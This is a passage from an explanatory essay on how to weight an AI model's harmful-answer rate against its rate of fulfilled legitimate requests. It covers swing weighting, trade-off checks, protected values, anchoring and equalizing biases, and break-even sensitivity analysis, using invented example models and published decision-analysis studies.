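The weighted sum ranks the most harmful model first, but the product ranks it last, because a zero on either criterion makes the whole score zero. The zero point of the safety scale therefore acts as a hidden limit. If the evaluator moved it from 5% to 10% and kept the same exponents, the most harmful model would score 0.5 on safety and 0.90 in total, and would rank first.

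Ranking models by a product gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their scores, so a product is an additive model with curved value functions. An evaluator who only wants each extra point of harm to lower the total more than the last can keep the weighted sum and curve the safety scale. This avoids the hidden limit as long as the curve stays finite at the worst level.

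### One preference, four sets of weights

Drug assessment has the same problem, since a weighted sum can recommend a drug that barely works because it is very safe. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared the weighted sum and the product with two other rules. The multi-linear rule is a weighted sum with extra terms that multiply the criteria together. The Scale Loss Score, for a benefit score *u*₁ and a safety score *u*₂, is

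$$\left(\frac{1}{u_1}\right)^{w} + \left(\frac{1}{u_2}\right)^{1-w}$$

and lower is better. It becomes infinite when either score is zero.

People's preferences shouldn't depend on which formula the analyst uses, so Menzies and colleagues took weights for the weighted sum and looked for weights that would give the same trade-offs under each of the other rules. They matched the trade-offs at the midpoint, where every criterion scores 0.5. With four equally important criteria, each weight of 0.25 in the weighted sum stayed at 0.25 in the product, became 0.20 in the multi-linear rule and became 0.30 in the Scale Loss Score. The multi-linear match is only approximate.

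A weight can have the same value in a weighted product as in a weighted sum, but it means the same thing only where the scores are equal. With two criteria and a weight of 0.25 on benefit, three points of benefit always offset one point of risk in the sum. In the product, the number of points needed is three times the ratio of the benefit score to the safety score. For a weak, safe drug that scores 0.1 on benefit and 0.9 on safety, that is a third of a point. For a strong, dangerous drug with those scores reversed, it is 27 points.

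The choice of rule changed what Menzies and colleagues would conclude from a trial of two antidepressants and a placebo. About 45% of patients responded to fluoxetine and 37% to the placebo, but fluoxetine caused more nausea, insomnia and anxiety. With equal weights on the four criteria, the probability that fluoxetine had a better balance of benefit and risk than the placebo was 7% under the weighted sum, 9% under the multi-linear rule, 37% under the product and 47% under the Scale Loss Score. Menzies and colleagues recommended an option when its probability of being better exceeded 80%, so they would recommend the placebo under the first two rules and neither option under the other two.

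The placebo did worse under the last two rules because its response rate was close to the bottom of the scale. Menzies and colleagues had set the bottom at 20%, and a lower value would have reduced the penalty.

They also simulated trials of two drugs with a single benefit and a single risk, weighted equally. When one drug was better on both, all four rules usually agreed. But when a drug with 50% benefit and 50% risk faced one with 20% benefit and 10% risk, the weighted sum recommended the first drug in 2% of trials, the product in 70% and the Scale Loss Score in 90%. The product and the Scale Loss Score had trouble telling very dangerous drugs apart. When both drugs had a 90% risk and one had more benefit, the weighted sum recommended the better one in 75% of trials and the product in only 27%.

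Menzies and colleagues recommend the product or the Scale Loss Score because both satisfy two principles they adopted at the outset: extreme risk or negligible benefit should rule a drug out, and people should tolerate less extra risk for a given gain as the benefit grows. They show which rules fit those principles, but they didn't ask whether patients or doctors hold them. An evaluator of AI models has to ask the panel, and the delay question is one way to do it.

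### When people refuse to trade

A panel member may say that no number of fulfilled requests could make up for one set of working instructions for a nerve agent. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a value protected when people resist trading it for anything else, especially money. They propose that protected values come from rules about what a person may do and not only from concern about consequences. For example, people with a protected value about forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing.

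Some people are offended by being asked to make a trade-off at all. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give the example of asking people what their children are worth in money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, argue that some comparisons damage the value being compared, as when someone disqualifies themselves as a friend by putting a price on the friendship.

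There is a good argument for turning such refusals into limits. A refusal is an infinite exchange rate, and Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that a single infinite answer makes the average infinite. Two people with conflicting refusals can make a decision impossible. Pressing the refuser might produce a number, but not one they believed. A limit keeps the refusal out of the average, and the rest of the panel's trade-offs can apply to the models that pass. The limit should be explicit because it is a premise added to the rubric to reach a verdict, and Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators record any such premise.

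However, a limit on the overall harmful-answer rate doesn't satisfy someone who refuses to trade harm for helpfulness. A 2% limit still allows 20 harmful answers on the invented traffic, and a limit of zero would exclude Models A, B and C. It makes more sense to set a very strict limit on the kind of harm the person refuses to trade, such as working instructions for weapons of mass destruction, and to weight the other harms.

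The reply to this argument is that people drop many of their refusals when asked to reconsider them. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people said whether certain acts, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, were unacceptable however great the benefits. When they were then asked to think of a benefit that would justify each act, the share of refusals fell from 48% to 34%. For acts they hadn't been asked to reconsider, it stayed at about 46%.

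People were also less likely to hold to a refusal when the risk was small. Another experiment asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause deaths, allergies or extinctions. The table shows how often they approved when the benefit was certain. The right-hand column covers cases where people had said they would accept the wheat only if it caused no harm, or not even then.

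| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If the harm had infinite weight, a chance of 1 in 10 million would be as unacceptable as a certainty. People may round such a small chance down to zero, so Baron and Leshner ran a further experiment that varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People with protected values responded to the amount about as much as people without them, and Baron and Leshner conclude that these values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

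Some refusals seem genuine. Even at the lowest risk and with a certain benefit, people with protected values still refused in 57% of cases. In a small online study reported in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, Poliquin found that 17% of refusals gave way when people had to accept or reject a specific trade, but only 3% did when people had to name an amount and could say that no amount would be enough. The way an evaluator asks the question therefore affects how many people keep refusing.

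Offering money can also harden people's opposition to trading away something they hold sacred. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes an experiment on a deal over Iran's nuclear program, in which people who held the program sacred supported the deal less, and expressed more anger, when it included money. But Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. They may have thought more clearly about the trade, or the wording may just have persuaded them.

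If a panel member refuses, the evaluator should therefore challenge the refusal once, fairly, before writing a limit. The evaluator can show the models side by side, since Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected people's approval of harmful decisions when they judged one alone, while total harm mattered when they judged two together. The evaluator should also state the risk both as a probability and as a count. A chance of 1 in 10 million per request sounds negligible, but over 10 million requests it means one expected harmful answer. If the person still refuses, the evaluator should ask what level of risk would rule a model out and make that the limit.

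If the person drops the refusal, they can answer questions about trade-offs, but their answers need extra care. Poliquin asked people how much compensation they would need for losses of different sizes. People without a protected value asked for proportionately more when the losses covered a wider range. People who had a protected value but agreed to trade did not, so they are probably even more likely than other panel members to give weights that ignore the range.

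### The weights after a limit

A limit usually removes the options with the most harm, so it shrinks the swing in harm that the safety weight covers. Suppose the panel decides that a one-point drop in harm is worth 12 points of fulfilled requests. Across Models A, B and C, the swing in harm from 3% to 1% is then worth 24 points, and the swing in helpfulness from 70% to 90% is worth 20. The safety weight on local scales is 24 / 44, or about 0.55, and Model B wins.

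Now the evaluator sets a 2% limit on harm, which excludes Model C. The remaining swing in harm, from 2% to 1%, is worth 12 points, and the remaining swing in helpfulness, from 70% to 85%, is worth 15. The safety weight should fall to 12 / 27, or about 0.44, and B still wins. If the evaluator keeps the old weight of 0.55, the implied exchange rate rises from 12 to about 18 points of helpfulness per percentage point of harm, and A becomes the winner even though C wasn't winning before it was removed.

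A limit can also change the weights on a fixed reference scale. No remaining model can do worse than the limit, so an evaluator may want to make it the worst level on the scale. For example, a scale might run from 0% to 5% for harmful answers and from 50% to 100% for fulfilled requests, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If a 2% limit on harmful answers becomes the new worst level, the harm range shrinks to two fifths of its width, and the safety weight has to fall from 0.7 to about 0.48 to keep the same exchange rate between harm and helpfulness.

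The evaluator should set any limits before choosing the ranges. The evaluator should also publish the limits next to the weights, because a stricter limit can lower the safety weight.

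## Asking the swing questions and checking the answers

After fixing the limits, measures and ranges, an evaluator can ask how much each swing is worth. The usual procedure comes from a 1986 book by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. Edwards had earlier devised SMART, the simple multiattribute rating technique, in which people give the least important criterion 10 points and score the others upwards from there. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) revised the technique, partly to tie importance more clearly to the ranges. The last S in SMARTS stands for swings.

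### The questions

The steps below follow the 1986 procedure as *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes it. The questions are worded for Models A, B and C on the invented traffic of 10 million requests, and the evaluator asks them of one panel member at a time.

1. Show the worst and best level of each criterion and what it means in use. "At worst, the model gives 30 harmful answers, and at best 10. At worst, it fulfils about 7 million legitimate requests, and at best about 9 million."
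2. Describe a model at the worst level on everything. "Imagine a model that answers 3% of harmful requests and fulfils 70% of legitimate ones."
3. Ask for the first improvement. "You can improve one of these and must leave the other as it is. Would you cut harmful answers to 1%, or raise fulfilled requests to 90%?" The chosen swing gets 100 points.
4. Ask for the value of the other swing. "If that improvement is worth 100 points to you, how many points is the other one worth? Fifty points would mean it is worth half as much, and zero would mean it is worth nothing."
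5. If there are more criteria, ask which swing the person would choose next and how many points it is worth, always starting from the same imagined model.
6. Divide each score by the sum of the scores to get the weights.

*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a survey of lung cancer patients, explained the points in nearly the same way, except that 50 points meant an improvement was "half as important" as the top one. "Worth half as much" is probably safer, because people tend to forget the ranges when they hear "important". *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a survey of diabetes patients, included a useful check for step 5. When someone gave a lower-ranked swing more points than a higher-ranked one, a message pointed this out and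 asked them to confirm.

Suppose the panel member would raise fulfilled requests first, so that change scores 100, and scores the cut in harmful answers at 60. The panel member's choices are invented, like the models. The scores add up to 160, so the weights are 100/160 = 0.625 for helpfulness and 60/160 = 0.375 for safety.

- A: 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0 = 0.375
- B: 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.656
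- C: 0.375 × 0 + 0.625 × 1 = 0.625

Model B wins by a small margin. The exchange rate is (0.375 / 2) / (0.625 / 20) = 6. Because the helpfulness range is ten times as wide as the safety range, the exchange rate here is always the harm swing's score divided by ten. If the score were 50, the rate would be 5, and B and C would tie.

The number in step 4 therefore matters a great deal. Edwards and Barron's SMARTER method skips that step and calculates the weights from the ranking alone, with a formula that gives 0.75 to the first of two criteria and 0.25 to the second. For these models, a panel member who would raise fulfilled requests first gets an exchange rate of 3.3, which makes C win, and one who would cut harm first gets 30, which makes A win. B could never win, whatever number the panel member would have given in step 4. SMARTER does better when there are more criteria and the ranking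 carries more of the information. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, where most people had three to five criteria, it gave the same best option as swing weighting for 77% of them.

### Checking with a trade-off question

The trade-off method is another way to get the same information. The panel member compares two options and adjusts one until they are equally good. Models A and C can serve as the options because the first swing question was in effect a choice between them. Improving only harm from the imagined starting point gives Model A, and improving only helpfulness gives Model C.

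"You preferred Model C, which answers 3% of harmful requests and fulfils 90% of legitimate ones, to Model A, which answers 1% and fulfils 70%. How far could C's 90% fall before you liked the two models equally?"

Write *x* for the answer and *v* for the value function on fulfilled requests, running from 0 at 70% to 1 at 90%. Two equally good options have equal totals, so

$$w_{\text{safety}} \times 1 + w_{\text{help}} \times 0 = w_{\text{safety}} \times 0 + w_{\text{help}} \times v(x)$$

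and the safety weight is *v*(*x*) times the helpfulness weight. With weights of 0.375 and 0.625, *v*(*x*) has to be 0.6, which on a straight line is 82%. A consistent panel member should therefore say that cutting harm from 3% to 1% is worth as much as raising fulfilled requests from 70% to 82%. That is 12 points of fulfilled requests for 2 points of harm, or an exchange rate of 6 again.

The evaluator needs the answer to the first swing question to know which rate to adjust. If the panel member had preferred A, no fulfilled-request rate up to 90% would have made C as good, so the evaluator would have had to raise A's harmful-answer rate instead. The evaluator should also recheck answers at the very end of the range. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 of 373 people lowered the adjustable criterion to its worst level, which implies that the other criterion is worth nothing. A panel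 member who lowered C's fulfilled-request rate to 70% would be calling a model with 30 harmful answers as good as an otherwise identical one with 10, and most people who gave that answer would probably want to change it.

The evaluator should then restate the result as consequences. By the conversion given earlier, an exchange rate of 6 means that one harmful answer counts as much as about 60,000 fulfilled legitimate requests. This is often the first time the person sees what their answers imply, and they may not accept it.

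If the panel member says 78% instead of 82%, the exchange rate is 4, the harm swing is worth 40 points, and the trade-off is about 40,000 requests for each harmful answer. C then replaces B as the best model. The evaluator shows the panel member both figures, 60,000 and 40,000, and asks which is closer to their view and why. They might say that most refused users lose a minute rewording the request, which favours the higher figure, but that most of the extra harmful answers would also be minor, which favours the lower one. If they settle on 55,000, the harm score becomes 55, the matching fulfilled-request rate is 81%, and B stays just ahead of C.

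If the swing and trade-off answers conflict, the panel member can revise either one. Most people have never thought about how many legitimate requests a harmful answer is worth, so they are partly working out their view as they answer. The evaluator can stop when the panel member accepts the score, the matching rate and the consequences together. It is better to hide the models' totals until then, because someone who knows that 45 points makes one model win and 55 makes another win could easily choose the number to get the winner they prefer.

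### Curved value functions

Both sets of answers above assume a straight-line value function, in which each percentage point is worth the same across the range. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, following Fischer, point out that the shape of the value function changes the weights in the trade-off method but not in the others. Swing weights stay the same because swing questions compare only the ends of the ranges, which score 0 and 1 whatever the shape in between.

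The totals can still change. On the curve for harm from the earlier example, a rate of 2% scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. The weights stay at 0.375 and 0.625, but B's total falls to 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.619. C's total is still 0.625, so C now wins. A curve affects only B, because B is the only model in the middle of the ranges.

To find the curve for fulfilled requests, the evaluator asks, "For which rate is the rise from 70% to that rate worth as much as the rise from that rate to 90%?" Suppose the answer is 78%. That rate then scores 0.5, and with straight lines on either side of it, 85% scores 0.79 instead of 0.75. Together with the curve for harm, this brings B's overall score to about 0.645, ahead of C again.

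The same curve changes which trade-off answers count as consistent. The fulfilled-request rate that scores 0.6 is 80.4% on the curve, compared with 82% on the straight line. If a panel member scores the harm swing at 60 and answers 82% in the trade-off question, the two answers agree on the straight line, but on the curve the second implies a harm score of 67. An evaluator who finds a mismatch should check the value functions before deciding that the person has contradicted themselves.

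Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe their earlier finding that people's answers to midpoint questions shift toward the first value an analyst suggests. They found that the shift is smaller when the analyst suggests no value or also starts from the other side. The evaluator should therefore leave the question open, as above, rather than start with "Would 80% be about halfway?"

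### The artificial starting model

Nobody would want to release the model in step 2, because it scores worst on both harm and helpfulness. It is also an unlikely model, since models that refuse many legitimate requests don't usually answer the most harmful ones. A panel member who finds it absurd may stop imagining it and rely on a general feeling about how important harm and helpfulness are.

With two criteria this is a small problem, because both improved versions are models on the list, and the evaluator can ask the panel member to compare A with C. The problem is bigger with more criteria. Patients in Whichello and colleagues' study had to consider a glucose monitor that was at its worst on all seven criteria: it was inaccurate, took a lot of effort, needed four finger pricks a day, cost €250 a month, often irritated the skin, gave little information and had no alarm. They found the swing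 questions harder to understand and answer than a series of choices between two realistic devices. In Veldwijk and colleagues' study, which had five criteria and instructional videos, more than 65% of patients found both kinds of task easy.

Pape avoids the problem by starting from an ordinary option, in his case an average organisation. The panel could likewise start at the neutral levels used earlier, 3% harmful answers and 80% fulfilled requests, and compare improvements to 1% and 90%. At an exchange rate of 6, the reduction in harmful answers is worth 12 points of fulfilled requests, while the increase in fulfilled requests is worth 10. The same panel member would now reduce harm first and score fulfilled requests at 83. The safety weight rises from 0.375 to 0.55, and the order of the models is still B, C, A.

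With the ordinary starting point, the swing questions don't cover the range between 70% and 80%, and Model A is at the bottom of that range. If falling from 80% to 70% is much worse than failing to rise from 80% to 90%, the straight line will make A look better than it should. A comes last here anyway, but if the scores were closer, the evaluator would have to ask about that range separately.

### Anchoring and round numbers

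Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. In the experiment that made it famous, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10% guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65% guessed 45%.

Weighting methods themselves include such a number. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) had students weight the criteria for choosing a mode of transport by two methods. SMART starts at 10 for the least important criterion, and swing weighting starts at 100 for the most important. SMART gave lower weights to the least important criteria than swing weighting did, and higher weights to the most important ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Rezaei on a problem with known correct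 weights, in which both methods gave the less important criteria too much weight and the more important ones too little.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results suggest how large the difference can be. They had 407 people, mostly students, compare jobs they had thought of themselves, on two to five criteria each. Among people with five criteria, the largest weight averaged 6.2 times the smallest under SMART and 3.5 times under swing weighting. Among the 25 people with two criteria, the ratios were 2.8 and 2.3, a difference of about a fifth. If the panel member in the example had differed by the same proportion, a score of 60 in the swing questions would correspond to about 50 in SMART, where B and C tie.

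A quick remedy is to ask the question in both directions. Suppose a panel member gives the cut in harmful answers 60 points when the rise in fulfilled requests is set at 100. Later in the session, the evaluator says, "Call the cut in harmful answers 10 points. How many points is the rise in fulfilled requests worth?" The consistent answer is about 17. If the panel member says 25, that implies the cut in harmful answers is worth 40 points out of 100 instead of 60, and the evaluator should show them both results.

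The best-worst method builds this idea in. People compare the most important criterion with all the others, then all the others with the least important one. In the 2022 study, it gave lower weights to the less important criteria and higher weights to the more important ones than SMART and swing weighting did. Rezaei and colleagues take this as a sign of less bias. That is plausible given the experiment with known weights, but nobody knew the students' true weights for transport, and a method can also spread weights too far apart. Rezaei devised the best-worst method and has co-written much of the research that favours it, so independent tests would be useful.

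The trade-off method gives no starting score, but Sun and colleagues argue that the criterion used in every comparison also acts as an anchor. With three criteria, an evaluator needs two comparisons, and can pair either the most important or the least important criterion with each of the others. They predicted that using the most important criterion in both comparisons would raise the weights of the most and least important criteria and lower the weight of the middle one, and that using the least important would do the reverse. In their study, 336 people evaluated apartments on three criteria. Anchoring significantly affected the weights, and using both reference criteria, which Sun and colleagues call the best-worst trade-off, reduced this effect.

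This form of anchoring can't arise with only harm and helpfulness, because there is only one possible pair, but it can once the evaluator separates harmful answers into two kinds, say weapons and fraud. If the panel member values the rise in fulfilled requests most and the cut in fraud answers least, the evaluator should ask for trade-offs against both. Even with two criteria, the first number the evaluator proposes can act as an anchor. To check for this, the evaluator can start C's fulfilled-request rate at 90% and lower it, then start at 70% and raise it. Answers of 84% and 79% would put the exchange rate somewhere between 7 and 4.5.

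Sun and colleagues' review found that warning people about anchoring or urging them to think harder often has limited effects. Changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently.

Round numbers cause a similar problem. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked swing questions, 62% of people used only multiples of ten, and only 2% ever went below 10. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may be using the numbers only to rank the criteria. A panel member who thinks in tens would choose between 50, 60 and 70 for Models A, B and C, and one step moves the exchange rate by a whole point.

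Rounding is a bigger problem when the ranges are very unequal. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed by 1.49 points in harmful-answer rate and 0.03 points in refusal rate. Someone with an exchange rate of 6 should score the harm swing at 100 and the refusal swing at about 0.3. Hardly anyone would write 0.3, which is another good reason to treat such a small difference as zero. When the measures are percentages, the trade-off question is the best remedy for rounding because its answer is in meaningful units.

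### Equalizing

People also tend to give different criteria similar weights, whatever the criteria are. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) compared five weighting methods in an experiment with 146 students choosing between kinds of public transport. Swing weighting, SMART and dividing a fixed number of points all showed more of this bias than the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method.

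The two patient surveys show how big the effect could be. Both compared swing weighting with a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between invented options and a statistical model estimates the weights from their choices.

| | Swing weighting | Choice experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 459 diabetes patients, seven criteria: largest weight divided by smallest | 1.4 | 14.9 |
| 307 lung cancer patients, five criteria: weight on five-year survival | 31–33% | 59–63% |

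The diabetes patients' swing weights were nearly equal. It is hard to believe that cost and accuracy matter only slightly more than the format of the display. The lung cancer patients gave more weight to a rise in five-year survival from 10% to 40% than to a change in hair loss, but the difference was much smaller than their choices implied. Relative to the other four criteria together, survival counted more than three times as much in the choices as in the swing scores. These were online surveys with no interviewer to question the answers, so the swing weights may be worse than those from a supervised session. The choices may also exaggerate the main criterion, for a reason given below under prominence, so equalizing may not explain the whole gap between the columns.

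On local scales, equal weights imply an exchange rate equal to the helpfulness range divided by the safety range, which is 20 / 2 = 10 for Models A, B and C, and about 0.02 for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The equalizing bias therefore pulls every panel member towards a rate that depends on which models are in the comparison, not on anyone's values. For A, B and C, it also favours Model B, which wins at any rate between 5 and 15. If a panel member scores both swings near 100, the evaluator should suspect that they had no opinion, and ask the trade-off question before accepting the result.

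### Splitting a criterion

Researchers have known since the 1980s that a criterion tends to receive more total weight when people weight its parts separately. Much of this happens because people tend to spread weight evenly across the criteria they are given. If seven criteria each get about a seventh of the weight, splitting one of them in two gives its parts about two eighths together.

There are good reasons to separate kinds of harmful answer in AI evaluations, but doing so can raise the weight on safety even when the harm is the same. Suppose the panel member scores the whole harm swing at 60 and the swing in fulfilled requests at 100, which gives safety a weight of 60 / 160, or 0.375. The evaluator then divides harm into weapons-related answers and all others, and the panel member scores these two swings at 50 and 40. The safety weight rises to 90 / 190, or about 0.47, and the exchange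 rate rises from 6 to 9.

In an additive model, the scores for the parts must add up to the score for the whole, so the evaluator can check the answers directly. After scoring the swing for each kind of harm separately, the panel member scores the swing in which both go from worst to best together. If the separate scores add up to 90 and the joint swing scores 60, at least one answer has to change. The evaluator can't assume that 60 is right, since thinking about weapons separately may have reminded the panel member of something they overlooked when considering the overall rate.

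Another remedy is to weight in levels. Pape first compared broad areas of work with each other, then the processes within each area, and then the decisions within each process, because comparing decisions from unrelated processes often leads to arbitrary judgements. For an AI evaluation, the panel would first weigh harm as a whole against helpfulness, and then divide harm's weight among the kinds of harm. In the 2021 experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, this structure reduced equalizing under all five methods. The top-level question has to describe the joint swing in all kinds of harm, because if it only mentions "harm", the panel will judge how important harm is in general instead of judging the swing.

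### Prominence

In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic showed the prominence effect, in which people favour the most important criterion more when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option to match the other. Suppose someone says that Model C would be as good as Model A if it fulfilled 82% of legitimate requests. C actually fulfils 90%, so they should choose C. But when asked to choose, they may pick A because it does better on harm, which makes the choice easier to justify.

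*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other ways of asking. People leaned towards the option that was better on the main criterion when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one. They did so less when they matched options or put a money value on them. Ratings on a scale fell in between.

In the swing procedure, step 3 is a choice, step 4 is a rating, and the trade-off check is a matching task. Harm is probably the prominent criterion for most panel members. If so, step 3 will lead some of them to name harm first even though their matching answers would put fulfilled requests first. The lung cancer patients' choices may have favoured survival for the same reason, in which case the right weight lies between the two columns of the table.

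The remedy is to check the choice against a matching answer. If someone names harm first, the evaluator asks how far A's harmful-answer rate could rise before C would be just as good. An answer above 1% is consistent with the choice. If the person says that C is already better, or that they can't see why A should win, the evaluator shows them both models' consequences and lets them choose again. Matching has its own weaknesses, so if the person thinks it over and still prefers A, that is a reason to doubt the matching answer.

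### Comparing the methods

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had each person use five methods on the same jobs. The methods were SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs, direct weighting, in which people simply write down numbers, and the analytic hierarchy process. The usual scale for the analytic hierarchy process turns the phrase "slightly more important" into a ratio of 3, while an alternative "balanced" scale turns it into 1.5.

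| Method | Average ratio of the largest weight to the second | Share of people with the same best option as in swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.2–1.5 | |
| Trade-off method | 1.4–1.6 | 81% |
| Direct weighting | 1.3–1.6 | 86% |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 | 81% |
| Analytic hierarchy process, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 | 85–89% |
| Analytic hierarchy process, usual scale | 3.8–3.9 | 76–80% |

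All five methods gave the same best option for 69% of people, and the same complete order for 56%. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, as long as they use more than one. Their results support using more than one method better than they support choosing freely among them. Even swing weighting and the trade-off method disagreed about the best option for about one person in five, among people who had only three options to rank. The experiment also doesn't show which methods respond properly to ranges, which Fischer found direct weighting did far less well. Showing people the ranges on screen made no difference to their answers in the analytic hierarchy process, perhaps because they had already seen the ranges in the other tasks or because they ignored them.

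People chose each phrase about equally often whichever scale the analyst used, so the weights depended largely on how the analyst converted phrases into numbers. If the panel member calls the rise in fulfilled requests slightly more important than the cut in harmful answers, the exchange rate on the usual scale is 10 / 3, or 3.3, and Model C wins. On the balanced scale it is 10 / 1.5, or 6.7, and Model B wins. Comparing every pair also takes many questions. Ten criteria need 45 comparisons, while swing weighting needs nine ratings after the first choice. The extra comparisons do let the analyst check for contradictions, and Yang and colleagues have the AI model that weights their rubrics revise inconsistent comparisons.

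The trade-off method asks about definite amounts, but people find it hard to answer consistently. On a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (least consistent possible), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants averaged 0.15 with three criteria and 0.29 with five. All 36 people who were perfectly consistent had said that every criterion was equally important.

The experiment on 200 people and nuclear waste sites, *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, also tested pricing out, which Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen did not include. In this method, people say how much money each swing is worth to them, and the ratio of the amounts gives the ratio of the weights. Pricing out disagreed most with the other methods, but came closest to the weights that managers at the US Department of Energy had given for the same problem. The study recommends using pricing out together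 with the trade-off method, the latter with an interviewer who helps people resolve inconsistencies.

That recommendation depends on treating the managers' weights as the standard. The managers knew the sites far better than the participants did, but they also had a department's interests and may have had different values. Agreement with them doesn't prove that a method captures what someone else wants. The recommendation still suggests a third check for an AI panel, in which the evaluator asks how many weeks of delay, or how much money, the panel member would accept for each swing separately. If they would accept three weeks for the cut in harm and five for the rise in fulfilled requests, the harm score is 60 again.

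When weighing harm against helpfulness, a sensible default is to ask the swing questions and then check the answers with a trade-off question. The swing questions take a few minutes and show which criterion to adjust. The trade-off question then makes the evaluator compare amounts of harm and helpfulness. Because there are only two criteria, there is no chain of comparisons that could become inconsistent. With five or more criteria, the evaluator should use the trade-off check only on the pairs of criteria that could change which option wins.

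Some people will still be unable to settle on one number. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, adapted swing weighting to accept lower and upper bounds instead. They applied it to getting rid of an invasive crayfish in Sweden, using the judgments of an expert with more than 30 years' experience. Several options were bad across the whole range of his answers, so the managers could rule them out without a more exact weight. In the same way, a panel member might only be able to say that the harm swing is worth between 40 and 80 points. Model A comes last at every score in that range, so the evaluator can drop it and spend the rest of the session on whether the score is above or below 50, which decides between B and C.

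## Testing the weights against disagreement, error and new models

Model B wins at an exchange rate of 6, but the panel member who gave that rate could easily have said 4 on another day. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much the rate can change before a different model wins.

### Finding where the winner changes

Two models tie when the extra helpfulness of one exactly makes up for its extra harm. With straight-line value functions, models *x* and *y* tie at

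$$\text{break-even exchange rate} = \frac{f(x) - f(y)}{h(x) - h(y)}$$

where *f* is the fulfilled-request rate and *h* the harmful-answer rate. For B and C this is 5 / 1 = 5, and for A and B it is 15 / 1 = 15, so C wins below 5, B wins between 5 and 15, and A wins above 15. A and C tie at 10, but this doesn't matter because B beats both of them there by 5 points of fulfilled requests.

The table gives the same two break-even points in every unit the example has used. All the numbers are invented.

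| | B and C tie | A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 5 | 15 |
| Score for the harm swing, with the helpfulness swing at 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Safety weight on local scales | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Safety weight on raw percentages | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Legitimate requests given up per harmful answer prevented | about 50,000 | about 150,000 |

If one panel member scores the harm swing at 60 and another at 140, they disagree by more than a factor of two about how bad a harmful answer is, but both choose model B, so they don't need to settle the disagreement for this decision. If they score it at 40 and 60, they are much closer together but choose different models, so the disagreement is worth discussing further.

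A curved value function changes the break-even points. On the earlier curve, where a harmful-answer rate of 2% scores 0.4 instead of 0.5, B wins only when the harm swing scores between 62.5 and 125.

Errors in the measured rates move them too, often by more. Suppose the evaluator tested B and C on 1,000 separate harmful requests each. The one-point difference between them then has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, so C might be no more harmful than B. With 10,000 requests each, the margin is about 0.4 points, and the break-even rate could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.8. For a panel member with a rate of 6, more tests would help more than another round of questions about weights. Giving both models the same requests usually helps too, because some of the random variation cancels out.

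### Rerunning a score with other weights

Decision analysts routinely finish by testing how a result responds to its assumptions. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* places this test after the calculation of overall values, and warns that the analyst may then have to return to the weighting stage.

Some AI evaluations do a version of this by trying a few other weightings. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that use tools keep private data to its proper purpose, recalculates its ranking with equal weights on the core components, with extra weight on severe leaks and with extra weight on leaks in free text. The rank correlations with the original ranking are 0.983, 0.983 and 0.933 respectively, where 1 means an identical order.

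All three look reassuring, but the top three models on the public half of the test changed in the free-text version. A correlation over the whole ranking can stay high while the top model changes, so it is a poor guide for someone who only wants to pick the best one.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety interventions in groups of AI agents, tests its weights more thoroughly. It combines three measures into one index and tries weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for each, which makes 27 combinations. The two groups it compares differ significantly in all 27, although the gap ranges from 1.25 to 3.05 standard deviations.

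The range of weights is hard to interpret because each measure enters the index as a number of standard deviations from its average. The size of a standard deviation depends on how much the systems in the study happened to differ, so this is a kind of local scale. Readers can't tell from "0.5 to 1.5" which exchange rates between harm and helpfulness the test covered. Break-even points avoid this problem because readers can compare them with their own exchange rate.

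### Keeping only the verdicts that hold across a set of weights

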